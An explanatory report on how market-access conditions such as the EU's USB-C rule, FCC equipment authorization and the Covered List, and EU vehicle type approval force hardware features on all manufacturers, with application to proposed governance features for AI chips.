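# Market-access conditions that made hardware mandates uniform across manufacturers

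## What makes a hardware rule bind every manufacturer?

A hardware mandate requires every product of a given class to contain a stated physical or firmware feature (firmware is the low-level software built into a device). One way to enforce a mandate is to withhold something manufacturers need, such as customs clearance, a technology licence or the right to print a logo on the box. A rule that does this is a market-access condition, which allows a firm to import, sell, register, export or connect a product only if the product meets a stated requirement.

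EU law, for example, requires phones and other listed devices that charge by cable to have a USB-C port, whatever their brand, according to the Irish communications regulator ComReg's *Common Charger Directive (CCD)*. The EU introduced this rule by amending the Radio Equipment Directive, which already set the terms for selling devices that use radio, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Big (USB-C)hanges on the horizon*. The rule has covered phones, tablets, headphones and similar devices since 28 December 2024, and laptops had a longer deadline. The USB-C port is the hardware mandate, and the ban on selling phones without one is the market-access condition. Apple, which had used its own Lightning connector on the iPhone for a decade, had to change the port or stop selling new iPhones in Europe, and it switched to USB-C more than a year before the deadline.

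### Why voluntary adoption stalls

The EU had first tried to get a common charger by agreement. Phone makers signed a memorandum of understanding in 2009, and in February 2013 the signatories reported that 90 percent of new devices supported the common charger. According to MacRumors, the figure was so high because it included iPhones, on the ground that Apple sold an adapter. The European Commission credited the voluntary approach with cutting the number of charger types from 30 to three within a decade, but said it "could not deliver a complete solution", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Port authority* (2021).

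Apple already used USB-C on its MacBooks and the iPad Pro, so engineering was not what held it back. But it charged a great deal for Lightning chargers and accessories, as Fortune (2021) pointed out. Computing quoted Apple's argument that mandating a single connector "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it". This argument has some merit, because a law that names one connector delays the adoption of a better one until the law is amended. Any mandate that prescribes a design instead of a result has the same problem.

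Phone buyers had some reason to like a common port. But many hardware mandates concern features that buyers do not value at all, so manufacturers have much less reason to adopt them voluntarily. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two vendors, A and B, sell nearly identical chips for $10,000 each, and each chip costs $7,500 to make. Buyers purchase 2,000 chips a year, half from each vendor. For every $100 by which one vendor's price exceeds the other's, 40 of those purchases move to the cheaper vendor. Suppose also that a feature adds $500 to the cost of making a chip and buyers consider it worthless.

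| Invented example | A's sales | A's profit | B's sales | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adds the feature | 1,000 | $2.5 million | 1,000 | $2.5 million |
| Only A adds it and charges $10,500 | 800 | $2.0 million | 1,200 | $3.0 million |
| Only A adds it and still charges $10,000 | 1,000 | $2.0 million | 1,000 | $2.5 million |
| Both must add it and both charge $10,500 | 1,000 | $2.5 million | 1,000 | $2.5 million |

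If A acts alone and charges for the feature, it loses a fifth of its sales. If it absorbs the cost, it keeps those sales but loses the same amount of profit. A price in between barely helps, since A's profit peaks at about $2.03 million, at a price of $10,250. When both vendors must add the feature, the rule creates no price gap between them, so no buyers switch. Buyers pay for the feature instead, at $500 a chip in this example, though pass-through (the share of a cost increase that appears in the price) is often incomplete. Higher prices might also lead some buyers not to purchase at all. If total purchases fell by 2 percent, each vendor would lose 20 sales and $50,000 in profit, about a tenth of what A loses by acting alone.

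In the same example, a promise between the two vendors would be fragile. If both agree to add the feature and charge $10,500, but A then quietly drops it and returns to $10,000, A sells 1,200 chips and earns $3.0 million. B has the same incentive to defect. A market-access condition removes that incentive, because a vendor can no longer earn anything in that market from a chip without the feature.

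This works only if the condition applies to everyone who sells to the same buyers. If a vendor C, outside the rule, offers a comparable chip at $10,000, A and B will both lose sales to it, just as a vendor that acts alone would, and they will have good reason to lobby against the rule.

### Five questions for comparing conditions

Conditions that look alike on paper can reach very different sets of makers. Five questions bring out the differences.

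1. Which act does the condition block? It may be import, sale, registration, export or the use of a brand. An import rule leaves a domestic factory alone when it sells at home. An export rule has no hold on a maker that ships nothing from the country that wrote it, and a rule on sales may miss a company that builds equipment for its own use.
2. Who decides whether a product passes? This can be a government agency, a laboratory that the agency recognises, or the private owner of a patent, an operating system or a trademark. A private owner can apply one rule across many countries, but only while makers need what it owns.
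3. How does a maker show compliance? Under type approval, a government certifies the design before anyone may sell or register a single unit. Under self-certification, the maker issues its own legal declaration, and the authorities check it afterwards if at all.
4. Who is the liable party, meaning the firm the law can punish when a non-compliant product reaches the market? If the maker has no office or assets in the country, a penalty may be worth little unless the law can also reach the importer or the retailer.
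5. What is exempt? The commonest exemption is grandfathering, which spares products that someone approved, made or sold before the rule took effect. Its importance depends on how long the old products stay in use.

The EU's charging-port rule binds every manufacturer mainly because it bars non-compliant devices from sale in the EU. Any maker that wants European customers must therefore comply, wherever its factories are. When negotiators reached their deal, Fortune (2022) reported that the rule covers devices "regardless of their manufacturer". EU legislators set the requirement, and national authorities enforce it. Makers declare compliance themselves, and authorities can take action against the maker or, for goods from abroad, the importer. The rule exempts devices that charge only wirelessly and units that were already on the market when it took effect.

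### Feature requirements and producer exclusions

The USB-C rule is a feature requirement, which sets a condition on what a product must contain, whoever makes it. Governments also use producer exclusions, which bar products because of who made them. Border officials can turn away shipments under either kind of rule, but only a feature requirement puts the same hardware in every product. A firm whose product lacks the required feature can redesign it and return to the market. A producer exclusion gives the remaining firms no reason to change their products, and the excluded firm can't regain access by redesigning its own.

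China's AI chip market is a rough example of a rule that applies to a supplier rather than to a hardware feature. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need approval to import Nvidia's chips even when those chips comply with US export rules. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44 percent from a year earlier, to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The import approvals were not the only cause, since US export restrictions and Beijing's promotion of local suppliers both contributed. This pressure on Nvidia changed who sold the hardware, but nothing in it required Huawei to put a particular feature in its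 chips.

A feature requirement can also fail to make hardware uniform if makers find it worthwhile to build a separate version for the market that imposes it. When the United States limited the performance of chips that firms could export to China, Nvidia designed reduced models for Chinese buyers, including the A800, the H800 and later the H20, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* tracks as separate products. Customers elsewhere kept buying the full versions. Apple, by contrast, switched to USB-C charging ports on iPhones worldwide. The likely reason for the difference is financial, since two connectors for one phone would have added cost for little gain, whereas most of Nvidia's customers were paying for the performance that the export rule removed.

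### The AI chip supply chain

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Several firms handle each chip before anyone uses it, and a market-access condition could in principle apply to any of them.

An AI chip designer, or vendor, usually owns no factory, so a foundry manufactures its chips. The leading US designers use TSMC of Taiwan, which etches the logic circuits and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the finished chips into machines, which a cloud operator runs in data centres to support its own products or to rent out. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon held more AI computing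 power than anyone else at the end of 2025.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google designs the overall architecture of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while Broadcom, another US chip firm, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, runs many of them itself and rents others to customers such as Anthropic. This complicates a rule on sales, because the only sale of the chip itself may be the one from Broadcom to Google, while the outside customer buys computing time. Such arrangements are no longer marginal, as Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

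Among US designers, Nvidia, Google and Amazon are the dominant providers, and AMD, Microsoft and Cerebras are among the challengers, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026). *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Nvidia had about 70 percent of the market in May. Meta also designs chips for its own data centres, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.

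A rule meant for every vendor has to reach Chinese designers and smaller vendors elsewhere. Huawei leads the Chinese designers, with 28 percent of its home market in the first half of 2026 against Nvidia's 34 percent. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments over the period. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) reported that Hygon and Moore Threads, another Chinese designer, were projecting strong sales in July. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend 910C, so some of this hardware never passes through TSMC. A few smaller vendors are based outside both the United States and China, such as Axelera AI in the Netherlands and FuriosaAI in South Korea, which planned to produce 20,000 of its cards in 2026.

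### The features proposed for AI chips

Researchers have proposed several features that would let governments verify or limit how people use these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes location verification, which times a chip's replies to servers at known places; usage reporting, which uses counters to record how much computation a chip performs; and licences without which a chip slows down or stops. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes circuits that could slow AI work on a running chip by restricting the chip's access to memory.

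These features are at different stages of development. Ansari considers software-based location checks achievable in the near term. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, concerns such measures for exported chips. Tamper-resistant metering still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them.

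The case for covering every vendor is stronger for AI chips than it was for phone chargers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that an international AI agreement must control computing capacity wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. On that principle, one large vendor outside the rule could undo much of the benefit of binding the rest. Buyers in the two-vendor example were indifferent to the feature, but a buyer who expects a chip to report its location, or to stop working when a licence lapses, might pay extra for one that does neither. A vendor that added such features alone could therefore lose more than the cost of the hardware.

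## How does US equipment authorization keep devices off the market?

Most electronic devices that emit radio energy need an equipment authorization under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecommunications. Without one, nobody may import, market or sell them in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) lists phones, routers, drones and robot vacuums as examples. The requirement covers so many products because digital circuits emit some radio energy even without an antenna. Equipment authorization began as a way to prevent radio interference, but the FCC now also uses it to shut out particular manufacturers. Congress used a similar ban to get caption decoders into televisions.

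### The ban in the Communications Act

Until 1968 the FCC could act against people who used an interfering device, but not against the firms that made or sold it. By the time anyone noticed the interference, the device might be in thousands of homes. A Senate report called the resulting enforcement problem "tremendous", according to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

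Section 302 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 302a) forbids anyone to manufacture, import, sell, offer for sale, ship or use a device that fails to comply with the FCC's rules. It exempts carriers that transport devices without trading in them, devices made solely for export, and devices for the federal government's own use.

Because the ban applies to "any person", the FCC can pursue an importer or a shop when it cannot reach the manufacturer. A person can violate the ban without intending to, although the FCC considers intent when it sets a fine. If offenders hold no FCC authorization, the FCC must issue a citation and give them a chance to stop before it can fine them.

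### How a device gets through

Suppose a company in Taiwan wants to sell a new wireless speaker in the United States. The speaker contains a radio transmitter, so it needs certification, the stricter of the FCC's two procedures. A laboratory measures the speaker's emissions, and the company sends the results with an application to a telecommunication certification body, a private organisation that the FCC recognises for this purpose. The certification body reviews the application and grants the certification, as the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains. It must check whether the speaker meets the technical limits and whether any legal bar applies, such as a ban on the manufacturer.

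The FCC delegates type approval to laboratories and certification bodies, which makes them a possible weak point. In May 2025 it stopped recognising any that a prohibited entity owns or controls, and required the rest to report every ownership stake of 5 percent or more. Some kinds of device also need FCC guidance before approval. A rule that took effect in June 2026 gives those applications priority if a "Trusted Test Lab" did the testing (FCC, 2026).

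One certification covers every unit of the design. The company marks each speaker with an FCC ID, a code that identifies the design and the firm responsible for it, and anyone can look the code up in a public database. If the company later alters the speaker, the alteration may qualify as a "permissive change", which keeps the existing certification. The smallest permissive changes need no filing.

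A product without a transmitter, such as a computer monitor, can usually take the other route, the supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier has the product tested and declares that it complies, without applying for approval. There is no central database of these declarations.

A supplier's declaration is an easier route than certification, but it must name a responsible party in the United States, while the holder of a certification can be entirely abroad. Since 2022 a foreign applicant for certification has had to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers, but the agent is not responsible for the product. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to require a US-based liable party for certified devices as well. This party, normally the importer for foreign goods, would share liability with the certification holder.

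The law bars unauthorized devices from entry, but border officials have little information for identifying them. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) removed, in certain cases, the requirement to file Form 740, an import declaration. The FCC has since considered requiring the FCC ID on the outside of packaging, which would help customs officers spot boxes without one. Sony and the technology trade group ITI objected to the cost, and the FCC left the requirement out of its July 2026 order.

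### Online marketplaces

A device that gets past customs still has to be sold, and about 73 percent of US consumer electronics sales took place online in 2023, according to a figure the FCC cites. Online shoppers can't inspect the label before paying, so the July 2026 order requires marketplaces to show the FCC ID in the listing.

Under the amended rule, a marketplace is "marketing" another seller's device if it lists the device and also provides a service such as warehousing, order processing, billing or delivery. Retail trade groups had argued that a platform can't offer something for sale without owning it. The FCC answered in the order that auctioneers and consignment shops routinely offer goods they don't own.

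A marketplace's duties depend on whether it handles the goods. If it sells its own products, or takes possession or ownership of another seller's, it must display an ID that matches the product. If it only hosts the listing, it must check that the ID exists in the FCC's database and have the seller certify that it is accurate. The FCC's *Erratum* (2026) set the deadlines at 1 March 2027 for marketplaces that handle goods and 1 June 2027 for those that only host listings, replacing the order's original deadlines of 180 and 270 days.

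The display rule exempts used devices, small sellers, products under a supplier's declaration and old listings that remain unedited. The FCC refused to create a safe harbour for platforms acting in good faith, but said it was unlikely to pursue a platform that had made reasonable checks but let through an isolated error.

A dishonest seller could pass the lighter check by copying a genuine ID from another product. CCIA, a trade association for internet companies, told the FCC that marketplaces had no reliable way to match IDs to products at scale. The FCC acknowledged the limits of its database and ordered its staff to modernise it. But it was less persuaded by the broader claim that platforms could not verify compliance, because they had already removed about three million illegal listings in six months under a voluntary programme.

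### The caption decoder: a ban used to require a feature

Limits on radio emissions restrict what a device may do, but they don't require manufacturers to add features for users. Congress has required such features through a separate part of the Communications Act, section 330 (47 U.S.C. 330). It used that section in 1962 to make televisions receive UHF channels, and again in the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990.

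Closed captions travel inside the television signal as hidden data, and a set needs a decoder to display them. Before the Act, viewers who wanted captions generally had to buy a separate decoder box. Most viewers could hear the programme and had little reason to pay for a built-in decoder, so no manufacturer stood to gain much by being the only one to add it.

The Act directed the FCC to require built-in decoders in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more, whether made in the United States or imported for use there. Section 330(b) made it unlawful to manufacture, assemble or import such a set, or to ship one in interstate commerce, except in accordance with the FCC's rules. Both provisions took effect on 1 July 1993. Because they applied to domestic and foreign manufacturers alike, no brand could undercut the others by leaving the decoder out.

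The caption requirement did not apply to televisions already in people's homes, so captions spread to most households only as families replaced their sets. The screen-size limit also excluded small sets and, later, the phones and tablets people began using to watch video. In 2010, Congress extended the requirement to smaller screens where manufacturers could achieve it.

The 1990 Act also instructed the FCC to keep captions available as video technology developed, and the agency wrote new decoder rules for digital televisions in 2000. Congress specified the function and let the FCC revise the technical standard without a new law. This partly answers Apple's complaint about USB-C, that a hardware mandate holds back better designs.

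The FCC could not have imposed such a requirement on its own. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down its "broadcast flag" rule, a copy-protection requirement for digital televisions, because Congress had not authorized the agency to issue it.

### The Covered List and the 2022 ban

The Covered List is the FCC's list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. At first, it excluded particular producers. The FCC publishes the list under a law enacted in March 2020, but it can add a company only after Congress or a national security body finds such a risk.

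Products on the FCC's Covered List could originally still get an equipment authorization. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress told the FCC to end this, and in November 2022 the agency stopped authorizing new "covered" equipment. For the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, the ban applied to all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Applicants for certification now had to attest that their product was not covered, and listed firms could no longer use the supplier's declaration for any product.

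The ban's wording was narrower for three other Chinese companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. It applied to equipment for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. But a certification body can't tell from a camera's design whether a customer will install it in a corner shop or a power station. The FCC therefore required each company to submit a plan for preventing the prohibited sales, and refused new authorizations for such equipment until the full Commission had approved the plan.

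Hikvision and Dahua challenged the order in court, arguing mainly that their products did not belong on the list. In *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument, holding that Congress had ratified the list's contents in the Secure Equipment Act. But it threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which included anything "connected to" a wide range of economic sectors. The judges found it implausible that everything connected to food and agriculture, for example, was critical to national security.

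This partial victory did the companies little good, because the FCC would not approve any plan without a valid definition and had still approved none by late June 2026. A ban on certain uses had therefore blocked new authorizations for other uses too. In its July 2026 order, the FCC adopted a narrower definition, which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The FCC uses government lists of critical sectors and functions as guidance. Hikvision objected that the new definition differed little from the old one and proposed a fixed list of ten systems and assets instead. The FCC rejected the list because it left out systems in sectors such as communications and emergency services.

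### Products authorized before the ban

The 2022 order did not revoke existing authorizations. Listed companies could keep importing and selling older models, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described as often "functionally identical" to the banned ones. In October 2025, the FCC created a procedure for ending such sales, and it used that procedure on 26 June 2026. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) applies to equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier. Owners may keep using equipment they have already bought.

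Installers and distributors complained about the stock they would be left with. One small security firm reported $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and said all of its revenue came from the brand. The FCC replied that such losses did not outweigh the security risk and that alternatives were available. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the sales ban covers only the listed uses. The FCC relied on the October 2025 order for this ban, and Hikvision's challenge to that order was still pending in June.

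The FCC has treated older products differently at each stage:

| FCC action | New models | Models authorized earlier |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 order | No authorization for covered equipment | Import and sale could continue |
| October 2025 order | No authorization for devices with a listed firm's modular transmitter | FCC could now end import and sale |
| June 2026 notice | No change | Import and sale end if listed by 2024; use continues |
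| Additions of foreign-made products, from December 2025 | No authorization without an exemption | Import and sale continue |
| July 2026 order | No authorization for devices with certain components from listed firms | Import and sale continue |

### From whole devices to the chips inside them

Even with Huawei's products banned, other companies could still put Huawei's parts in their own. The FCC first dealt with modular transmitters, ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into larger products. Under the October 2025 order, which took effect on 26 December, a device that contains a covered modular transmitter can't get an authorization, whoever makes the rest of it.

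The order of 22 July 2026 extended this to "logic-bearing hardware components". The definition covers any physical component, from a single integrated circuit to a complete device, that meets either of two tests:

- It generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 cycles per second and uses digital techniques. This includes digital telephone equipment.
- It generates and uses radio-frequency energy in order to process data, for example to compute, store or transfer it.

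The threshold of 9,000 cycles per second, or 9 kilohertz, is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference. It excludes almost no modern processors, since a one-gigahertz chip runs about 110,000 times faster. The requirement for digital techniques or data processing narrows the definition more. A fluorescent lamp whose electronics oscillate above 9 kilohertz falls outside the definition because the lamp contains no logic. Plain battery cells, housings, resistors and bare motors are also excluded, though a battery management system is probably included.

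A component that meets the definition gets a product banned only if a company on the Covered List made the component and the FCC would have refused to authorize the finished device had that company made all of it. For instance, Huawei's telecommunications equipment is covered, so no manufacturer can get a new telecommunications device authorized if it contains a Huawei processor. An AI processor would easily fit the definition, but the rule matters only if the finished product needs FCC authorization.

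The rule took effect on 13 October 2026. The FCC gave manufacturers no long transition because it feared that they would "flood the market" with compromised devices. It exempted applications that were already pending, unless the applicant later adds or changes a logic-bearing component. Devices with an earlier authorization may stay on sale.

On 22 October the FCC blocked the first two products under the rule, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

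### Was the definition too vague?

Several trade groups had warned the FCC that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague a term to comply with. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said the term was "simply not specific enough" for companies to identify the banned equipment, and wanted the ban to cover only parts that can redirect users' data or make it visible. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, asked for bright-line rules that named the components.

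The FCC replied that it had taken most of the wording from its existing definition of a "digital device", which manufacturers already knew. The main difference is that the new definition includes components that transmit radio signals on purpose. The agency assigned its engineering office to answer questions about particular parts. It refused to limit the ban to parts that handle users' data, arguing that a compromised encryption chip could lie dormant for years and then disrupt a network without routing a message.

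The FCC has the stronger argument about what the term means. The definition is very broad, but that makes it fairly easy to apply, because almost any chip qualifies. It is harder for manufacturers to find out who made each chip. The bans on listed companies extend to their subsidiaries and affiliates, and *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, points out that no central list names every entity whose components trigger the prohibition. The FCC responded that companies should already keep a hardware bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts and their suppliers. It accepted that this would cost device makers money, but thought they were better able to pay than their customers.

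The FCC left software and firmware out of the component rule, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and declined a proposal to cover every component from a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. One commenter, Chris McGuire, asked it to list the chipmakers whose products Congress has restricted in federal procurement, including the Chinese foundry SMIC. The FCC said it had no power to do so. But if Congress or a security agency made the required finding about those firms' communications equipment, the component rule would apply to devices containing their chips.

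### Why bans on foreign production needed exceptions

In December 2025 the government also began listing whole categories of product according to where they were made. It listed foreign-made drones and their critical components on 22 December and consumer routers on 23 March 2026. Thompson Hine (2026) reports that it added power inverters and advanced robotic devices on 28 July. The entries name no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes them as widely understood to target China.

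These entries also affect companies that haven't been accused of any wrongdoing. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) points out that the restriction depends on where a router is produced, regardless of who makes it. An American brand that builds its routers abroad can keep selling its existing models, but whatever security features it adds, it can't get new ones authorized until it has moved production to a new factory.

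The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant a conditional approval, which exempts a product for a limited time so that the FCC can authorize it in the usual way. Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero obtained these approvals for routers in April 2026. According to *Covered List Roundup*, an applicant must commit to a plan for moving manufacturing to the United States. The government can therefore use the approvals to press for domestic production while keeping products available.

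A sudden ban on power inverters, which convert electricity from sources such as solar panels for use on the grid, is hard on buyers because they have few domestic products to switch to. The same shortage was one of the official reasons for listing inverters, given as the "lack of a secure U.S. supply chain for inverters" (Keller and Heckman, 2026). The FCC narrowed the inverter entry on 20 August, about three weeks after adding it (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

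The FCC used waivers to address a separate problem, created by its own October 2025 order, which prohibited any modification of covered equipment, including permissive changes. When the FCC added foreign-made drones and routers to the list a few months later, the ban extended to millions of devices already in use. A firmware update could count as a prohibited modification, so the order, though meant to improve security, would have stopped manufacturers from fixing security flaws. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, told the FCC that a blanket ban on changes would make its products and US airspace less safe.

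The FCC waived the prohibition for drone updates in January 2026, and for router updates on the day it listed the routers. Both waivers now run until 2029. Manufacturers needed separate waivers for hardware changes, because they may have to substitute parts during a shortage to keep building an authorized model. In May the FCC began granting one-year waivers for limited hardware changes to routers, after petitions from AT&T, the cable industry's trade association and the manufacturer Sercomm. It granted the first such waiver for a robotic device in October, while it was still considering permanent rules.

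## How do vehicle rules bind domestic and foreign makers?

Every new car sold in the European Union or the United States must have many safety features, whoever made it. In the EU, a public authority approves each design before anyone can register a car built to it, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks afterwards. The US Commerce Department added a third procedure in January 2025, which relies on manufacturers' declarations to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of connected cars.

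### EU type approval, step by step

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the procedure for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. For an ordinary car it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU country. It can choose any country, and a manufacturer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.
2. A technical service, meaning a laboratory that the authority has designated, tests vehicles that represent the design. The requirements range from seat belts and brakes to exhaust emissions. For a few simple items, such as horns and towing devices, the manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify.
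3. The authority checks that the manufacturer can keep its production in line with the design. After approval it repeats this check at least once every three years.
4. The authority grants the type approval. Other EU countries must then accept the design, unless they find a serious risk or a breach of the rules.
5. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved design.
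6. A national authority registers the car, which it may do only if the certificate is valid.

Registration makes the rule hard to avoid. An unregistered car can't use public roads, even if it gets past customs or comes from a factory inside the EU. The regulation also covers a vehicle's first use, so a company that built cars for its own fleet would need approval too. Data centres generally don't need comparable permission to switch on an AI chip.

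Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to supply the certificates as electronic data that registration authorities in every EU country can consult. This should make a forged certificate easier to spot.

The manufacturer has most of the legal responsibility, but importers and dealers also have duties. An importer must fix, withdraw or recall cars that don't comply. A dealer must check that each car has the required plate and documents. An importer that sells a car under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

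The EU used type approval to spread eCall, a device that phones the emergency services after a serious crash.

One weakness is that manufacturers choose which authority judges them and pay its fees, which gives a country that wants this business some reason to be lenient. The regulation limits the problem by allowing only one application for each design. If one authority refuses approval, the manufacturer can't take the same design to another country, and it must declare in each application that it hasn't done so.

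### One date for new designs, another for all new cars

Car models often stay in production for seven years or more. If a new requirement applied only to new designs, cars without the feature could remain on sale for most of a decade. If it applied to every car at once, manufacturers would have to redesign their whole range at the same time.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144, which covers general vehicle safety, sets two dates for most new features. From the first date, authorities must refuse to approve a new design that lacks the feature. From the second, they must treat the certificates of conformity of non-compliant new cars as invalid and refuse to register them. Cars already on the road aren't affected.

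The German Federal Ministry of Transport's *New vehicle safety systems* lists the stages, including these three:

| Stage | New designs | All newly registered vehicles | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 | Speed-limit warnings, reversing detection |
| C | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 | Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists |
| D | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2029 | Better direct vision for lorry and bus drivers |

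Manufacturers got more lead time for features that were harder to build. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) explains that the stage C features came later because they were more technically demanding. The EU also adjusted dates for particular designs. For example, makers of cars with hydraulic power steering had two extra years to add a system that steers the car back into its lane, but they had to include a lane-departure warning in the meantime.

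The EU's two-date method is stricter than the FCC's 2022 ban on Huawei and other listed firms. The FCC set no end date for those firms' existing models, whereas under the EU method a manufacturer knows from the start when it must stop selling the old design.

The second date would probably matter less for AI chips. Vendors tend to replace their leading designs every year or two, so a rule that applied only to new designs would cover most new chips fairly soon. But it would not cover an old design if a vendor kept making it because buyers preferred a chip without the feature.

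### UN Regulation 155 and the cars that left Europe

Countries negotiate UN vehicle regulations through a body in Geneva, and the EU includes many of them in its type-approval requirements. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, followed the stage B timetable. It applied to new designs from 6 July 2022 and to all newly registered cars, vans, lorries and buses, including those built to older designs, from 7 July 2024.

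The regulation requires a manufacturer to manage the risk of hacking throughout a vehicle's life. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's processes, including staff interviews, as well as tests of the car. Parts suppliers can't obtain this approval themselves. The car maker must show that it manages the risks its suppliers create, which it can do by putting security requirements in their contracts.

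Regulation 155 is a looser mandate than a rule requiring a USB-C port, because it doesn't prescribe a particular chip or circuit. For some older cars, though, compliance meant replacing a good deal of hardware. Motor1's *Cybersecurity Law Forces Porsche To Kill Gas-Powered Macan In Europe* (2024) reported that Porsche would have needed a new electrical architecture for its petrol-powered Macan SUV.

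The Macan went on sale in 2014, and Porsche had developed it before the regulation's details were final, according to Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*. In December 2023, the company said converting the car would cost too much. It planned to end EU sales the following spring so that buyers could receive and register their cars before the deadline, according to Carsifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023).

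Press reports at the time named nine models as casualties of the regulation. The forecasters at S&P Global Mobility checked the list in July 2024 and confirmed five:

- the Porsche Macan
- the Porsche 718 Cayman
- the Porsche Boxster
- the Audi R8
- the Audi TT

The Macan was described as the only model that its maker had officially retired because of the regulation. Audi had announced in 2019 that it would discontinue the TT, so the regulation was probably not the main reason for that decision.

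Porsche withdrew these cars because they were old designs with only a few years left to recover the cost of new electronics. Weak demand was not the reason, as sales of the 718 range rose 13 percent in 2023, to 20,518 cars, according to the motoring site AutoUA. S&P Global Mobility estimated that adapting even a simple existing model could cost more than $1 million, and thought it made sense to withdraw cars that sold in small numbers or were near the end of production. Manufacturers would have to pay to convert popular models that they planned to keep for several years.

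The regulation applied equally to European and Chinese manufacturers, but its timing favoured companies with newer designs, and the costs fell most heavily on those still producing old models. Hogg (2024), writing in *Fortune*, suggested that Chinese brands expanding in Europe might benefit from the withdrawals.

### Exemptions for small and leftover batches

The EU procedure is less strict for cars built in small numbers. A manufacturer can register up to 1,500 cars of one type a year across the EU under a lighter set of requirements. Alternatively, a single country can approve a type for up to 250 cars a year. That country may waive some EU requirements if it sets its own alternatives, but other countries can reject the approval if they have good reason to think those alternatives are weaker.

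Porsche's most expensive versions of the 718, the Cayman GT4 RS and the Boxster Spyder RS, could stay on sale because of their limited production, according to The Drive. But the small-series exemption only delayed the cybersecurity requirements, by two years compared with ordinary cars. The Vehicle Certification Agency says they apply to new small-series approvals from July 2024 and to existing ones from July 2026.

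The other exemption covers end-of-series vehicles, which are unsold cars that complied when they were built but whose approval has since expired. The cars must already be in the EU. The manufacturer must ask each country for permission and explain why the cars can't meet the new rules. The country then decides how many, if any, to accept. Permission can last up to 12 months after the approval expires, or 18 months for vehicles that several companies build in stages.

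A country can cap the number of end-of-series cars at 10 percent of the cars of the affected types that entered service there in the previous year. For example, if 5,000 cars of those types entered service, the cap would be 500. If 10 percent is fewer than 100 cars, the country may allow up to 100. It can instead limit the exemption to cars whose certificates had been valid for at least three months before the rules changed. Under either limit, a manufacturer gains little by stockpiling cars built to the old rules just before a deadline.

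### Did the rule spread beyond Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through markets. Companies that sell in a large, strictly regulated market often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make separate products. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C fits this pattern.

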